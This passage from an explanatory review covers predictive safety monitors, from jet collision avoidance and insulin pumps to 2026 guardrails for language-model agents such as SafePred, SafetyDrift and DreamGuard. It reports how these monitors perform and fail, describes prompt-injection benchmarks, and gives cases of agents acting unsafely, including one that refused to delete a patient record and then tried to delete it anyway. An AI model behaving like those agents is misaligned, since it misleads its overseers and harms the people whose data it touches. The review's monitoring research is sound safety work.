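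*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports the PROLOG trial, which tested a pump of this kind and had the control group that Auto GCAS lacks. The 103 participants, aged 6 to 72, used the system at home for three weeks and a pump and sensor without automatic suspension for another three, in random order. This crossover design allowed the researchers to compare each person's results with and without the system.

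| | With predictive suspension | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of time below 70 mg/dL | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Median share of time below 70 mg/dL | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Share of time above 180 mg/dL | 32% | 33% |
| Average glucose | 159 mg/dL | 159 mg/dL |
| Severe low-glucose events | 0 | 1 |

On average, participants spent about 45 minutes a day below the threshold instead of 65. The medians are closer together, so the typical reduction was probably less than 20 minutes. Glucose did not rise to compensate, although a monitor that withholds insulin could easily cause harm by raising it too far.

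The pumps paused insulin for an average of 104 minutes a day, or about five minutes for each minute of low glucose prevented. Some of those pauses were probably unnecessary, but a short pause does little harm, so the designers could use a sensitive threshold. A needless 5-G pull-up is a much bigger problem, which is why Auto GCAS waits until the last moment.

The comparison group also had sensors, so participants could see their glucose and eat something or change their insulin themselves. The trial therefore measured the benefit of adding automatic action to information. It supports the view that automatic action is more useful than informing someone, at least for a person who may be asleep.

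The trial's three weeks per treatment were too short to show an effect on severe events, and a difference of one event could easily be chance. Its main result is time below a threshold, which is a reasonable but indirect measure of harm. The measurements came from the same type of sensor that controlled the pauses, so sensor errors could affect both. Participants typically wore their sensors more than 90% of the time, and people outside a trial may wear them less.

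The system also failed to prevent more than two thirds of the low-glucose time, surely in part because earlier doses of insulin keep working during a pause. If someone takes a large dose for a meal and then doesn't eat, pausing the background insulin won't do much, and the person needs sugar.

#### From monitor to controller

Later systems, often called hybrid closed-loop systems, can increase insulin as well as pause it, so they can also reduce high glucose, which pausing alone could not do. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, uses a 30-minute glucose forecast to raise or lower the background insulin supply and can give extra doses when it predicts high glucose. Users still have to enter meals into the pump.

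But a sensor error can do more harm when the pump can add insulin. If the sensor wrongly reads high, such a pump may give a dose the person doesn't need, while a pump that can only pause delivery will at worst fail to pause. The prediction is now part of the controller, so something else has to check it.

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes such a check. (Alemzadeh also worked on the surgical-robot monitor.) The monitor uses rules about which commands are unsafe in which situations, such as giving more insulin while glucose is low and falling. The researchers tuned the rules' thresholds to each simulated patient, using data from runs with deliberately introduced faults.

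In tests on two simulated insulin systems, the monitor predicted hazards with fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the alternatives. When it also corrected the commands, it prevented 54% of the hazards.

*KnowSafe*, a 2023 successor from the same group, combined safety rules with a learned model that predicts how glucose will change. It prevented 92.8% of hazards in simulation, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for learned predictions alone. The researchers chose the faults and simulated the patients, so the figures are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how many people they would protect. Real pumps also fail in ways that nobody thought to simulate, such as a kinked tube.

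### What carries over to AI decisions

Auto GCAS works under unusually favourable conditions. A few variables describe the jet's motion, and engineers know the equations. The ground doesn't move, hitting it is always harmful, and a hard pull-up nearly always works if it starts in time. Conditions are less favourable for insulin pumps, because meals and exercise are hard to predict and pausing insulin takes time to work. This probably explains much of the difference in results between Auto GCAS, which pulls jets out of dives, and insulin monitoring, which cuts low-glucose time by about a third.

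The AI decisions most like these are those that control a well-understood machine, such as a cooling system, a robot arm or an aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor for aircraft that they intend for both human and AI pilots. It simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state and finds the smallest safety margin along the way. As that margin shrinks, the monitor gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup:

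command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

When λ is 0, the pilot has full control, and when λ is 1, the backup does. The pilot therefore keeps some control near the limit, whereas Auto GCAS takes over completely.

The researchers tested the monitor on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on G-forces and altitude and to leave a set area, and the monitor prevented this every time. This is stronger evidence than a test with a cooperative pilot, and the method doesn't require the pilot to be human. But an AI could search through millions of ways to break the limits in simulation, far more than a person can try in five flights.

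Decisions with social or commercial effects are much less like a dive. No equation predicts how a customer will react to an email, and people may disagree about whether the reaction is harmful. In light aircraft, false alarms became common as soon as the same flight path could be either an accident or a normal landing. Monitors for software agents could face the same problem, because many actions look the same whether they are harmful or not. For example, deleting 1,000 files may be what the user wanted.

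However, software agents often have a better fallback than an insulin pump, because a monitor can hold many of their actions, such as emails, with little harm. So a monitor for such an agent might work with less accurate predictions than Auto GCAS needs, as long as it doesn't hold up too many harmless actions.

### Claims that digital twins already check AI agents

In industry, *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* (van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, February 2026) sets out rules for AI agents in places such as hospitals, power plants and mines. An agent should only propose actions, and a digital twin should check them against the current state and the safety limits before they are carried out. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley write that this is "already working in production".

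The article's evidence for this is that members of the consortium, an industry group, already use digital twins in such places. That doesn't show how many of those twins check an AI agent's decisions, or how well they do it. The article gives no numbers for blocked actions, false alarms, missed hazards or accidents. The design is sensible, but the evidence for the claim is weaker than PROLOG, or even than the disputed list of F-22 saves, where outsiders can at least examine the individual cases.

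Companies that run these systems could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. They could record every proposed action and whether the twin blocked it, then have engineers judge a random sample of blocked and allowed actions without knowing which were which. For decisions where a mistake would do little harm, they could also use the crossover design, choosing at random each week whether the twin blocks actions or only records what it would have blocked.

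## How are the actions of language-model agents checked by prediction?

In 2026, several research groups published guardrails that predict what a language-model agent's next action will lead to. The groups tested these guardrails on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks in a test environment, so none of the results come from agents working for real users.

Unlike a jet, a language-model agent acts on inboxes, shared folders and web pages, which no equations of motion describe. The guardrail therefore has to learn from earlier runs or draw on a language model's general knowledge.

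Harm can also build up over many steps that each look harmless. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step is routine office work. Creating the link is harmful only because of what the agent did two steps earlier, so a guardrail that examines only the latest step will probably allow it.

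An agent's statements don't reliably predict its actions either. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an agent that refused to delete a patient's record "just for fun", then read the database anyway and tried to run code that would delete the record. The test covered only four tasks and used older models.

A guardrail can usually hold an agent's action, such as publishing a link, with little harm, which makes up for some of this.

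### SafePred: consequences in words

Chen, Liao and colleagues designed SafePred, a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen, after watching an agent set up a programming project (*SAFEPRED*, February 2026). To get the code running, the agent might change the computer's main version of Python, which solves the immediate problem but breaks other software that relies on the old version.

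Before any task starts, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies and adds a general one, that actions must serve the user's goal. Then the guardrail works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A second language model, which serves as the world model, receives the action, a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, the policies and up to seven recent steps.
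3. It describes what will change on the screen. It also describes the longer-term effect, such as whether the action creates an obstacle or can't be undone.
4. It lists the policies that the action would break, and a fixed rule turns that list into a risk score.
5. If the score is low enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the model writes advice, and the agent revises its plan and proposes a new action.

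In one run, the agent was about to execute a command that needed an administrator's password. The world model predicted that the agent would make up a password, "password", and write it into the command. After receiving the advice, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to type the real one.

The algorithm limits the number of attempts but has no fallback for when they run out, so a real deployment would need one, such as asking the user. The long-term prediction is also vaguer than the word "simulation" suggests, because the model makes a single judgement about the future from the present screen, with no fixed horizon. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because they consider long chains of predicted screens unreliable.

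SafePred was tested with GPT-4o as the agent on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. OS-Harm includes hidden malicious instructions and mistakes by the agent itself, while WASP consists of malicious instructions planted in websites. A language model judged whether each run complied with the policies.

| Benchmark | Complied without a guardrail | Complied with SafePred | Completed without a guardrail | Completed with SafePred |
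|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm (100 tasks) | 87.0% | 99.0% | 22.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP (84 tasks) | 54.8% | 97.6% | 63.1% | 97.6% |

These results are good, but they provide little evidence about delayed harm, which was the reason for using prediction. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks carry a long-term risk. The agent complied on 41 of them without a guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred. It also complied on all 44 with just a general safety prompt, though it then completed only one task.

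The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these 44 tasks as 35%, but that appears to be the figure for all 100 tasks, copied by mistake. The results for the other 56 imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44, one more than without a guardrail.

### Other guardrails that predict in words

SafePred predicts what an action will do. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail model, Vanguard, that also predicts what the agent will do next. Vanguard writes a short summary of how the run will probably continue, then labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. It blocks the action only if the label is "unsafe".

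In one example, an agent sets up graphics software that needs a particular driver. Later, for a different task, it proposes a newer driver. The update looks routine, but it would break the earlier work. Across four benchmarks with 400 to 2,000 attack cases each, attacks succeeded on average 39.7% of the time without a guardrail, 23.0% with existing defences and 7.1% with Vanguard. It is less certain that the predictions themselves produce such gains, since *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying on them more doesn't consistently help.

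*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) protects agents that operate a phone. It first checks the user's request, then predicts the next screen in words before each tap. Describing a screen takes much less computation than generating a picture of it, and safety rarely depends on what the buttons look like. The model answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83.2% for people. If errors were independent, a predictor with that accuracy would be right four times in a row only about a third of the time, which supports SafePred's decision not to chain predictions.

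With GPT-5.1 as the agent, SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks that the agent carried out from about 37% to 13%, but the share of low-risk tasks it refused rose from 1% to 22%. These rates are calculated from the weighted scores that the paper reports.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on the server supplying an agent's tools. It is built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. When the agent calls a tool, SafeMCP predicts the resulting state and blocks the call if that state is unsafe. If the state is risky but not unsafe, SafeMCP allows the call but removes dangerous tools from the agent's list for the next step. In the file example, it could let the agent move the file and then leave out the tool that creates public links. The agent can continue the rest of its task, but it can't keep rewording a request for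 a tool that is no longer on the list.

On ToolEmu, a benchmark with 144 instructions, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 42% to 99%, while its task success rate fell from 25% to 22%. But SafeMCP's training data used tools from the same benchmark, so it may do less well with unfamiliar tools.

### SafetyDrift: looking up the odds

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (March 2026) reduce everything the agent has done so far to a rough state and look up how often earlier runs in that state went wrong, without describing what will happen next.

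The state has three parts: the most sensitive data that the agent has accessed (five levels), the most powerful type of tool it has used (four levels), and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). The first two can only go up. Twelve rules then turn the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. If the file in the example contains sensitive data, the run looks like this:

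| Action | Most sensitive data so far | Most powerful tool so far | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and read the file | Sensitive | Reading | Mild |
| Move the file | Sensitive | Writing files | Mild |
| Create a public link | Sensitive | Network | Violated, if the link counts as irreversible |

The ratings depend heavily on the labels. If the file were labeled only "internal", the next level down, the same three actions would rate safe, mild and mild, and the public link would never count as a violation.

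To get the odds, Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often 285 recorded runs moved from each level to each other level. A run at "mild" stayed there at the next step 74% of the time, moved to "elevated" 13% of the time and went straight to "violated" 13% of the time. From "elevated", 7% went to "violated". The chance that a mild run reaches a violation within two steps is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

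The same calculation gives 46.3% for five steps. The monitor can store these probabilities in advance, so at runtime it only has to update the state, look up the probability and compare it with a threshold.

The odds vary widely with the type of task, so the monitor has a separate table for each type. The chance of a violation within five steps of "mild" is 85.1% in communication tasks but below 5% in debugging and system administration. In a communication task, the monitor would therefore probably stop the agent in the example as soon as it read the file.

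In a test on 72 runs, 38 of which contained violations, the monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. It also stopped four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs.

Task type alone predicts most of the violations in this test. Across all 357 recorded runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only six of the 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without observing the agent, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The monitor's strong result therefore doesn't show that watching the agent's steps adds much to knowing the type of task.

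The violation labels are also debatable. They depend mostly on which tools the agent used, so an email sent after the agent read sensitive data can count as a leak even if the agent removed all of that data from the email. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. The monitor uses the same kind of labelling to track the state, so it would repeat the mistake.

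#### Is the check really that fast?

The paper reports that the whole check, including working out the new state, takes less than 0.001 ms and runs over 60,000 times faster than a language-model judge. This is plausible for looking up a number, but fixed rules can work out the state for only 85% of steps. The monitor uses a language model for the other 15%.

The judge in the comparison took 588 ms per step. If the monitor's own judge takes about as long, the average is 0.15 × 588 = 88 ms per step, about seven times faster than judging every step. The slow checks also fall on steps with unfamiliar tools or files, where a delay is probably most worthwhile.

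ProbGuard, an earlier system originally called Pro2Guard, also learns from recorded runs how agents move between states. According to Dhodapkar and Pishori, it takes 5–28 ms to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state, using a general program for checking probabilistic models.

### DreamGuard: a compact running state

DreamGuard, from August 2026, combines some of the speed of a lookup table with some of a language model's grasp of content. For each proposed action, it does the following:

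1. A small language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. It doesn't write any text.
2. A neural network combines these with a running state, a fixed-size summary of the run so far. The check therefore doesn't slow down as the run gets longer.
3. The network predicts the next state, as it would be after the action.
4. From this prediction, it calculates one score for the risk that the action itself is hazardous and another for the risk that the run is heading for a hazard.
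5. It averages the second score over recent steps in two ways and combines both averages with the first score.
6. It returns "block" if the immediate risk is too high, "hold" if only the combined score is, and "pass" otherwise.

The network learns to score later hazards from training examples with graded targets. The step just before a hazardous one has a target of 1, the step before that about 0.51, and the one before that about 0.26. Earlier steps have a target of 0, so the network doesn't learn to raise the alarm at the start of every run that eventually goes wrong.

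The combination rule can turn several moderate warnings into a high overall score. Without the weights, scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 combine to give 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.79. Lin and colleagues set the alarm thresholds with the conformal method described earlier, using safe runs from SafetyDrift.

They trained DreamGuard on other runs from SafetyDrift and tested it on separate ones, then on three further benchmarks with the same thresholds:

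| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms |

DreamGuard works best on SafetyDrift, the data it was trained on. Elsewhere it misses about a quarter of the unsafe runs, and on AgentDojo it interrupts nearly three in ten safe ones. Llama Guard 4, a general content filter that doesn't predict anything, flagged somewhat fewer unsafe AgentDojo runs (67.4%) but only 6.3% of the safe ones, a trade-off many users would prefer.

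The SafetyDrift test was probably small. Lin and colleagues don't state its size, but the percentages fit flagging 26 of 27 unsafe runs and one of 27 safe runs. One more miss would have lowered detection to 92.6%. DreamGuard also receives the task description, so it may have learned the same shortcut of recognising which types of task often end in a violation.

In a live test, GPT-5.1 worked on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases from ASSE-Security, with imitation tools. Without a guardrail, 9 of the unsafe cases (18.75%) ended safely, compared with 35 (72.92%) with DreamGuard. Success on the harmless cases fell from 49 (94.23%) to 47 (90.38%). DreamGuard had a small lead over the best competing guardrail, TS-Guard, which did equally well on the harmless cases but handled three fewer unsafe cases safely.

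Unlike SafePred, DreamGuard doesn't suggest a safer action. In its published algorithm, "hold" and "block" both end the run, so the difference matters only if someone builds a procedure for reviewing held actions.

### Why does SafePred score 97.6% in one paper and 37.0% in another?

Chen and colleagues report safety of 97.6% or more for SafePred. When Lin and colleagues tested it on SafetyDrift, it flagged only 37.0% of the unsafe runs and took 7.7 s per call.

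The two percentages measure different things. The first is the share of all runs in which the agent complied with the policies, including many in which it would have complied without SafePred. Violations fell from 38 to 2 on WASP and from 13 to 1 on OS-Harm. If SafePred caused no new violations, it prevented about 95% of them on WASP and 92% on OS-Harm. Both figures are still far above 37.0%, so the choice of measure explains only a little of the gap.

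A bigger difference is that the agent in Chen and colleagues' tests could change its plan in response to SafePred's advice, so one good intervention could keep the rest of the run on track. On a recorded run, the agent can't change course, and SafePred gets credit only for raising a flag.

The tasks differ too. WASP's attacks are explicit instructions in web pages, which a language model can recognise as suspicious. SafetyDrift's violations are ordinary work with sensitive data, and a model that reads an email and finds nothing confidential in it may reasonably disagree with a label based on the tools used. SafePred flagged 44.4% of the safe runs in that test, a higher share than of the unsafe runs, so its judgements there were almost unrelated to the labels.

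SafePred's performance also depends on the model and policies it uses. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-Max, a large model, and took the policies from each benchmark's own paper. A version with a small model achieved 94% compliance on OS-Harm instead of 99%, even though the small model had been trained on examples from that benchmark.

But live use closes only part of the gap. In Lin and colleagues' live test, SafePred raised the share of unsafe cases that ended safely from 18.75% to only 41.67%, and success on harmless cases dropped to 67.31%. Each team found that its own system was the best. An organisation can't rely on either figure to predict how SafePred would do with its own agents, and would have to test it on its own tasks.

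### How much does the speed matter?

The guardrails differ in speed far more than they differ in accuracy:

| Guardrail | Time per check |
|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | Under 0.001 ms for the lookup, perhaps 88 ms on average with the judge |
| ProbGuard | 5–28 ms |
| DreamGuard | 16–34 ms, 25 ms on average |
| SeerGuard | About 1.7 s |
| SafePred | 7.3–19.4 s, as measured by DreamGuard's developers |

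The teams used different hardware and tasks, so only large differences between their results are informative. Over a run of 50 actions, DreamGuard would add about 1.3 s, while SafePred, at 7.7 s per call, would add more than six minutes. In Chen and colleagues' own tests of SafePred, average latency was about three times as high as without a guardrail, and the agent used nearly twice as much text.

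A seven-second delay would make a monitor useless for a car, but for an agent that can wait, it mainly adds expense and waiting time, though files and permissions can change while the check runs. A slow guardrail can also save time overall. Phone tasks took 3.35 minutes on average with SeerGuard and 3.49 without it, because the guardrail ended some runs early.

Checking every action with a fast guardrail, and adding a slow one only for actions that are hard to undo, would limit the delay.

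### Early warning and interception

Lin and colleagues also measured how often each guardrail intervened before the first action that would itself cause harm. DreamGuard did so in 96.3% of the unsafe runs from SafetyDrift but only 34.8% of those from ASSE-Security.

A guardrail checks each action before the agent carries it out, so it can prevent harm without intervening early. The second figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean the guardrail failed. If it lets the agent find and move the internal file but blocks the public link, the file stays private, even though stopping the agent at the hazardous step isn't an early intervention by Lin and colleagues' measure.

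One of their own examples works this way. An agent had to replace a vulnerable piece of software, and for seven steps DreamGuard's combined score stayed below 0.35, falling to 0.007 just before the end. At the eighth step, the agent proposed a request to a public website for Python software. The score jumped to 0.921 and DreamGuard held the action. There was no early warning at all, but the request never went out. (Whether it would have done any harm is another question, since checking that website seems a normal part of the job.)

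The detection rate counts a flag anywhere in a recorded run, including after the harm, so it doesn't measure interception either. The most important figure is the share of unsafe runs that the guardrail stops before or at the hazardous step. For DreamGuard on ASSE-Security, that figure must be between the 34.8% that it stopped early and the 77.2% that it flagged at some point. The published results don't narrow this wide range.

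A guardrail can also intervene early more often by stopping more safe runs. One that stopped every agent at its first step would nearly always be early. When Lin and colleagues left out the first stage of DreamGuard's training, early interventions on ASSE-Security rose from 34.8% to 63.0%, but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 92.0% of safe runs. The early-intervention rate also depends on which step counts as the first hazardous one, and two human reviewers of ASSE-Security chose exactly the same step only 79.6% of the time.

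Waiting can help because there is often little early in a run to distinguish a harmful task from a harmless one. When Xiong and colleagues limited Vanguard to the first quarter of each run, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on average across three benchmarks. The rate fell to 17.5% with half of the run and 7.2% with all of it.

An early warning is still valuable if a person needs time to investigate, or if the last step is too quick or too well hidden to catch. It can also save the agent an hour of work on a plan that the guardrail will eventually block. But where the harmful action can be held, it is usually better to stop the agent when it tries to create the public link than when it opens the file, because most agents that open an internal file never share it publicly.

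## Do predictions make language-model agents safer?

SafePred predicts what an action will do, judges the result against a list of policies, blocks some actions, and advises the agent. If it makes agents safer, any of these parts could be responsible, and the prediction might contribute little. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these parts in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*.

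### Optional advice and a mandatory gate

Zhao and colleagues ran the same agents under three conditions:

- **No prediction:** The agent chooses its actions without outside help.
- **Optional advice:** The agent can ask a world model what a proposed action would lead to, but it decides for itself what to do next.
- **Mandatory gate:** The world model checks proposed actions before they go ahead. If it predicts too much risk, the software blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation. The agent then proposes something else, which has to pass the same check.

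The world model was a language model that made predictions in the style of SafePred. In the main tests, it was the same model as the agent. The paper's abstract mentions seven agent models, but the results cover only the four in the tables below.

The digital tasks came from a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. It has 210 tasks in eight areas, including office work, finance and healthcare. The requests are harmless, but an agent can break rules while carrying them out, for example by opening a record it doesn't need. Each breach lowers a safety score out of 100, and a separate score measures how much of the task the agent completes. Here are the safety scores, with completion in brackets:

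| Agent | No prediction | Optional advice | Mandatory gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 (83.63) | 73.40 (84.42) | 85.10 (82.41) |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 (88.07) | 70.12 (88.21) | 72.20 (88.16) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 (85.69) | 62.54 (84.22) | 74.50 (77.26) |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 (89.81) | 75.12 (83.31) | 78.29 (85.15) |

The gate raised the safety score of all four agents. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points may be noise, because Qwen's score without predictions varied by 2 points over three sets of runs. GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work with the gate.

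Optional advice made Qwen and GLM less safe. Qwen's decline is probably real, since its score also fell by about 5 or 6 points when Gemini or DeepSeek gave the advice instead. The agents asked for advice in 25–47% of the digital tasks and usually changed their proposed action afterwards, but they corrected unsafe actions only 0–20% of the time.

The household tasks came from Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *IS-Bench*, which has 161 simulated scenarios with 388 risks. An agent might have to wipe a dirty plate before putting food on it, or turn off the stove after cooking. The table shows how often the agents finished the task and met every safety condition:

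| Agent | No prediction | Optional advice | Mandatory gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.98% | 24.22% | 22.36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.38% | 20.00% | 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.29% | 28.86% | 21.15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.50% | 22.00% | 26.00% |

Three of the four agents did worse with the gate than without predictions. For every agent except Qwen, the gate also lowered the rate at which they completed tasks, safely or not, by about 3.5 to 4.5 points. It raised the share of GPT-5.6-Terra's actions that failed from 6.08% to 12.66%.

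The household results don't show that the gate makes agents safer, and they are too noisy to show that it makes them less safe. Qwen's fall in safe success amounts to one run out of 161. GPT-5.6-Terra did 5.5 points worse with optional advice, but it never asked for any in these tasks, so predictions can't have caused the difference. Gemini's apparent gain may be due only to fewer runs being scored, since its percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without predictions and 31 in 94 with the gate.

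With the gate, the models also processed more text per task than they did with no prediction, averaging 6.31 times as much in the digital tasks and 3.15 times as much in the household ones.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test a gate that judges each action without predicting its effects, so the gains in the digital tasks could come from having a second check rather than from prediction.

### Accuracy and recall

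Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately from the agents' decisions. Seven models received the beginning of a recorded run and predicted whether a particular action up to six steps later would break a rule.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is a misleading measure here because most actions are harmless. Recall is the share of risky actions that the model catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky:

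| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions caught | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 5 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 89.5% |
| Recall | 20% | 80% |
| Share of warnings that are right | 67% | 30% |

Predictor A is more accurate but misses four out of five risky actions. A predictor that never gave a warning would still be 95% accurate.

The real models also had fairly high accuracy and weak recall. For several of them, recall dropped sharply after the first step while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Qwen3.5-27B's recall in the digital tasks was lower at every later step than at the first, whichever rules and prediction method it used. But recall stayed comparatively steady for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, and some models' recall recovered at later steps in the household tasks.

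The scoring makes long-range prediction look somewhat worse than it is. If a model predicts a leak at the fourth action and it comes at the fifth, the model is scored as wrong on both steps, though its warning would still be useful. The model also has to predict what the agent will do next, which can be hard even if it recognises harm well. A guardrail that checks every action before it goes ahead depends mainly on the first-step prediction.

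Training may help with longer horizons. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) presents a system trained to predict when a conversation will turn harmful, for example because the user has split a malicious request into innocent-looking parts. It predicted 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with false alarms in 12.3% of cases. Conversations are simpler than agents' work with files and accounts, but the result suggests that recall need not be weak at longer horizons.

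### Scrambled and reversed predictions

To find out whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered what the gate told the agents in the digital tasks. In four versions, they removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, or garbled its key words. In a fifth version, they reversed the prediction, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. They also tried replacing the prediction with the result of running the action in a sandbox. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

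| What the gate used | Safety | Completion | Safety × completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate or predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 | 70.1 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 | 66.3 |

Reversing the predictions gave the highest safety score in the table. Most actions are harmless, so the reversed gate blocked most of them, which left the agent few chances to break rules. With Gemini, the reversed gate scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.7 for completion.

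A safety score therefore means little without a completion score. Liu and colleagues combine the two in an overall score, which multiplies safety by a figure that depends mostly on completion. The last column of the table gives a simpler version, the product of the two scores divided by 100. By that measure, the gate with normal predictions is better than no gate for all four agents, by 5.9 points for Qwen but only 1.5 to 2.4 for the others.

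Qwen could stay safe when given unrelated explanations, though it finished less work. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the safety gains don't depend on what the predictions contain. But the test changed only the explanation and kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so it doesn't show that the gate could work without the prediction behind that judgement. Gemini's safety score fell when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled, so the explanation did seem to matter for that agent.

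### Checking each action in a sandbox

In the sandbox test, the gate applied the available safety checks to an action's actual effects in a copy of the current state, which removes the prediction error for that action. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with ordinary predictions to 82.4, and its completion score rose slightly. The other two agents' safety scores barely changed (Qwen's went from 85.1 to 84.7 and GLM's from 74.5 to 73.8).

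Even an exact check on one action can miss harm that results from several actions together, such as moving an internal file and later creating a public link to it, unless the check tracks earlier steps. The remaining violations could have come from gaps in the checks or from the agents' later decisions, and the scores don't show which.

The sandbox ran only the proposed action, so the test also can't show what a longer simulation would achieve. On the other hand, the benchmark's services were imitations, so a sandbox for a deployed agent would probably be less complete than the one tested.

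### From a correct warning to a safer decision

In one of the household runs, a correct warning failed to prevent a dangerous action. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug that stood next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulator, so it proposed pouring again. The danger hadn't changed, but this time the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the gate let the action through. The run failed both the safety check and the task.

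A better gate would record why it blocked an action and keep blocking that action until the danger had gone. If the agent couldn't remove the danger, the gate could prompt a person to move the mug.

Agents can also treat a prediction as permission to act. In one digital task, an agent prepared a compliance report and consulted the world model, which found no violations. The agent took this as confirmation and filed the report, but the benchmark's evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

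An earlier experiment by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, removed prediction errors by letting agents try any move in an exact copy of the environment before acting. Nine agents, each based on a different model, had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way to a place, move objects with a robot arm, and solve a puzzle by pushing boxes. On average across the tasks, six agents succeeded less often with the copy than without it, two improved slightly and one stayed the same.

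Some agents rarely used the simulation. One consulted it in 7% of tasks and GPT-5 in 21%. Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in almost every task, but its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell in all four kinds of task. Agents often planned repeatedly without making progress, or misread the simulated result. Others used the simulation only to confirm what they already intended to do. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents simulate several alternatives and compare them.

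These results concern success at games and puzzles, not safety, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. But GPT-5.6-Terra still tended not to consult a world model in its household runs. One possible remedy is the method described in *Internalizing the Future* (2026), which trains agents to make their own forecasts and penalises them for misplaced confidence.

### When an accurate warning does damage

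Even an accurate monitor can make an agent worse by interrupting work that is going well. Suppose an agent would complete 80 of 100 tasks, and a monitor flags 18 of the 20 runs that would fail and 8 of the 80 that would succeed. If the monitor's advice rescues only 2 of the failing runs and ruins 4 that would have succeeded, the agent completes 78 tasks.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports cases in which an intervention made an agent abandon a correct answer. One agent had to name a Cantonese slang term for Westerners and immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". A second model that was monitoring for failures intervened three times, and the agent ended up answering in Chinese characters instead. In one set of runs, such interventions turned 11 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 7 wrong answers.

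The same research tested a monitor that, given one failing run and one successful run, would rate the failing run as more likely to fail 94% of the time. According to the paper's abstract, its interventions still lowered one agent's performance by 26 percentage points and barely changed another's. These monitors checked for wrong answers, not harm. A guardrail that relies on advice needs the agent to recover, unlike a gate that blocks a dangerous action.

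*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. The equivalent test for a safety guardrail would be to run the same tasks with and without it and count how many end both safely and successfully.

### Where predictions do help

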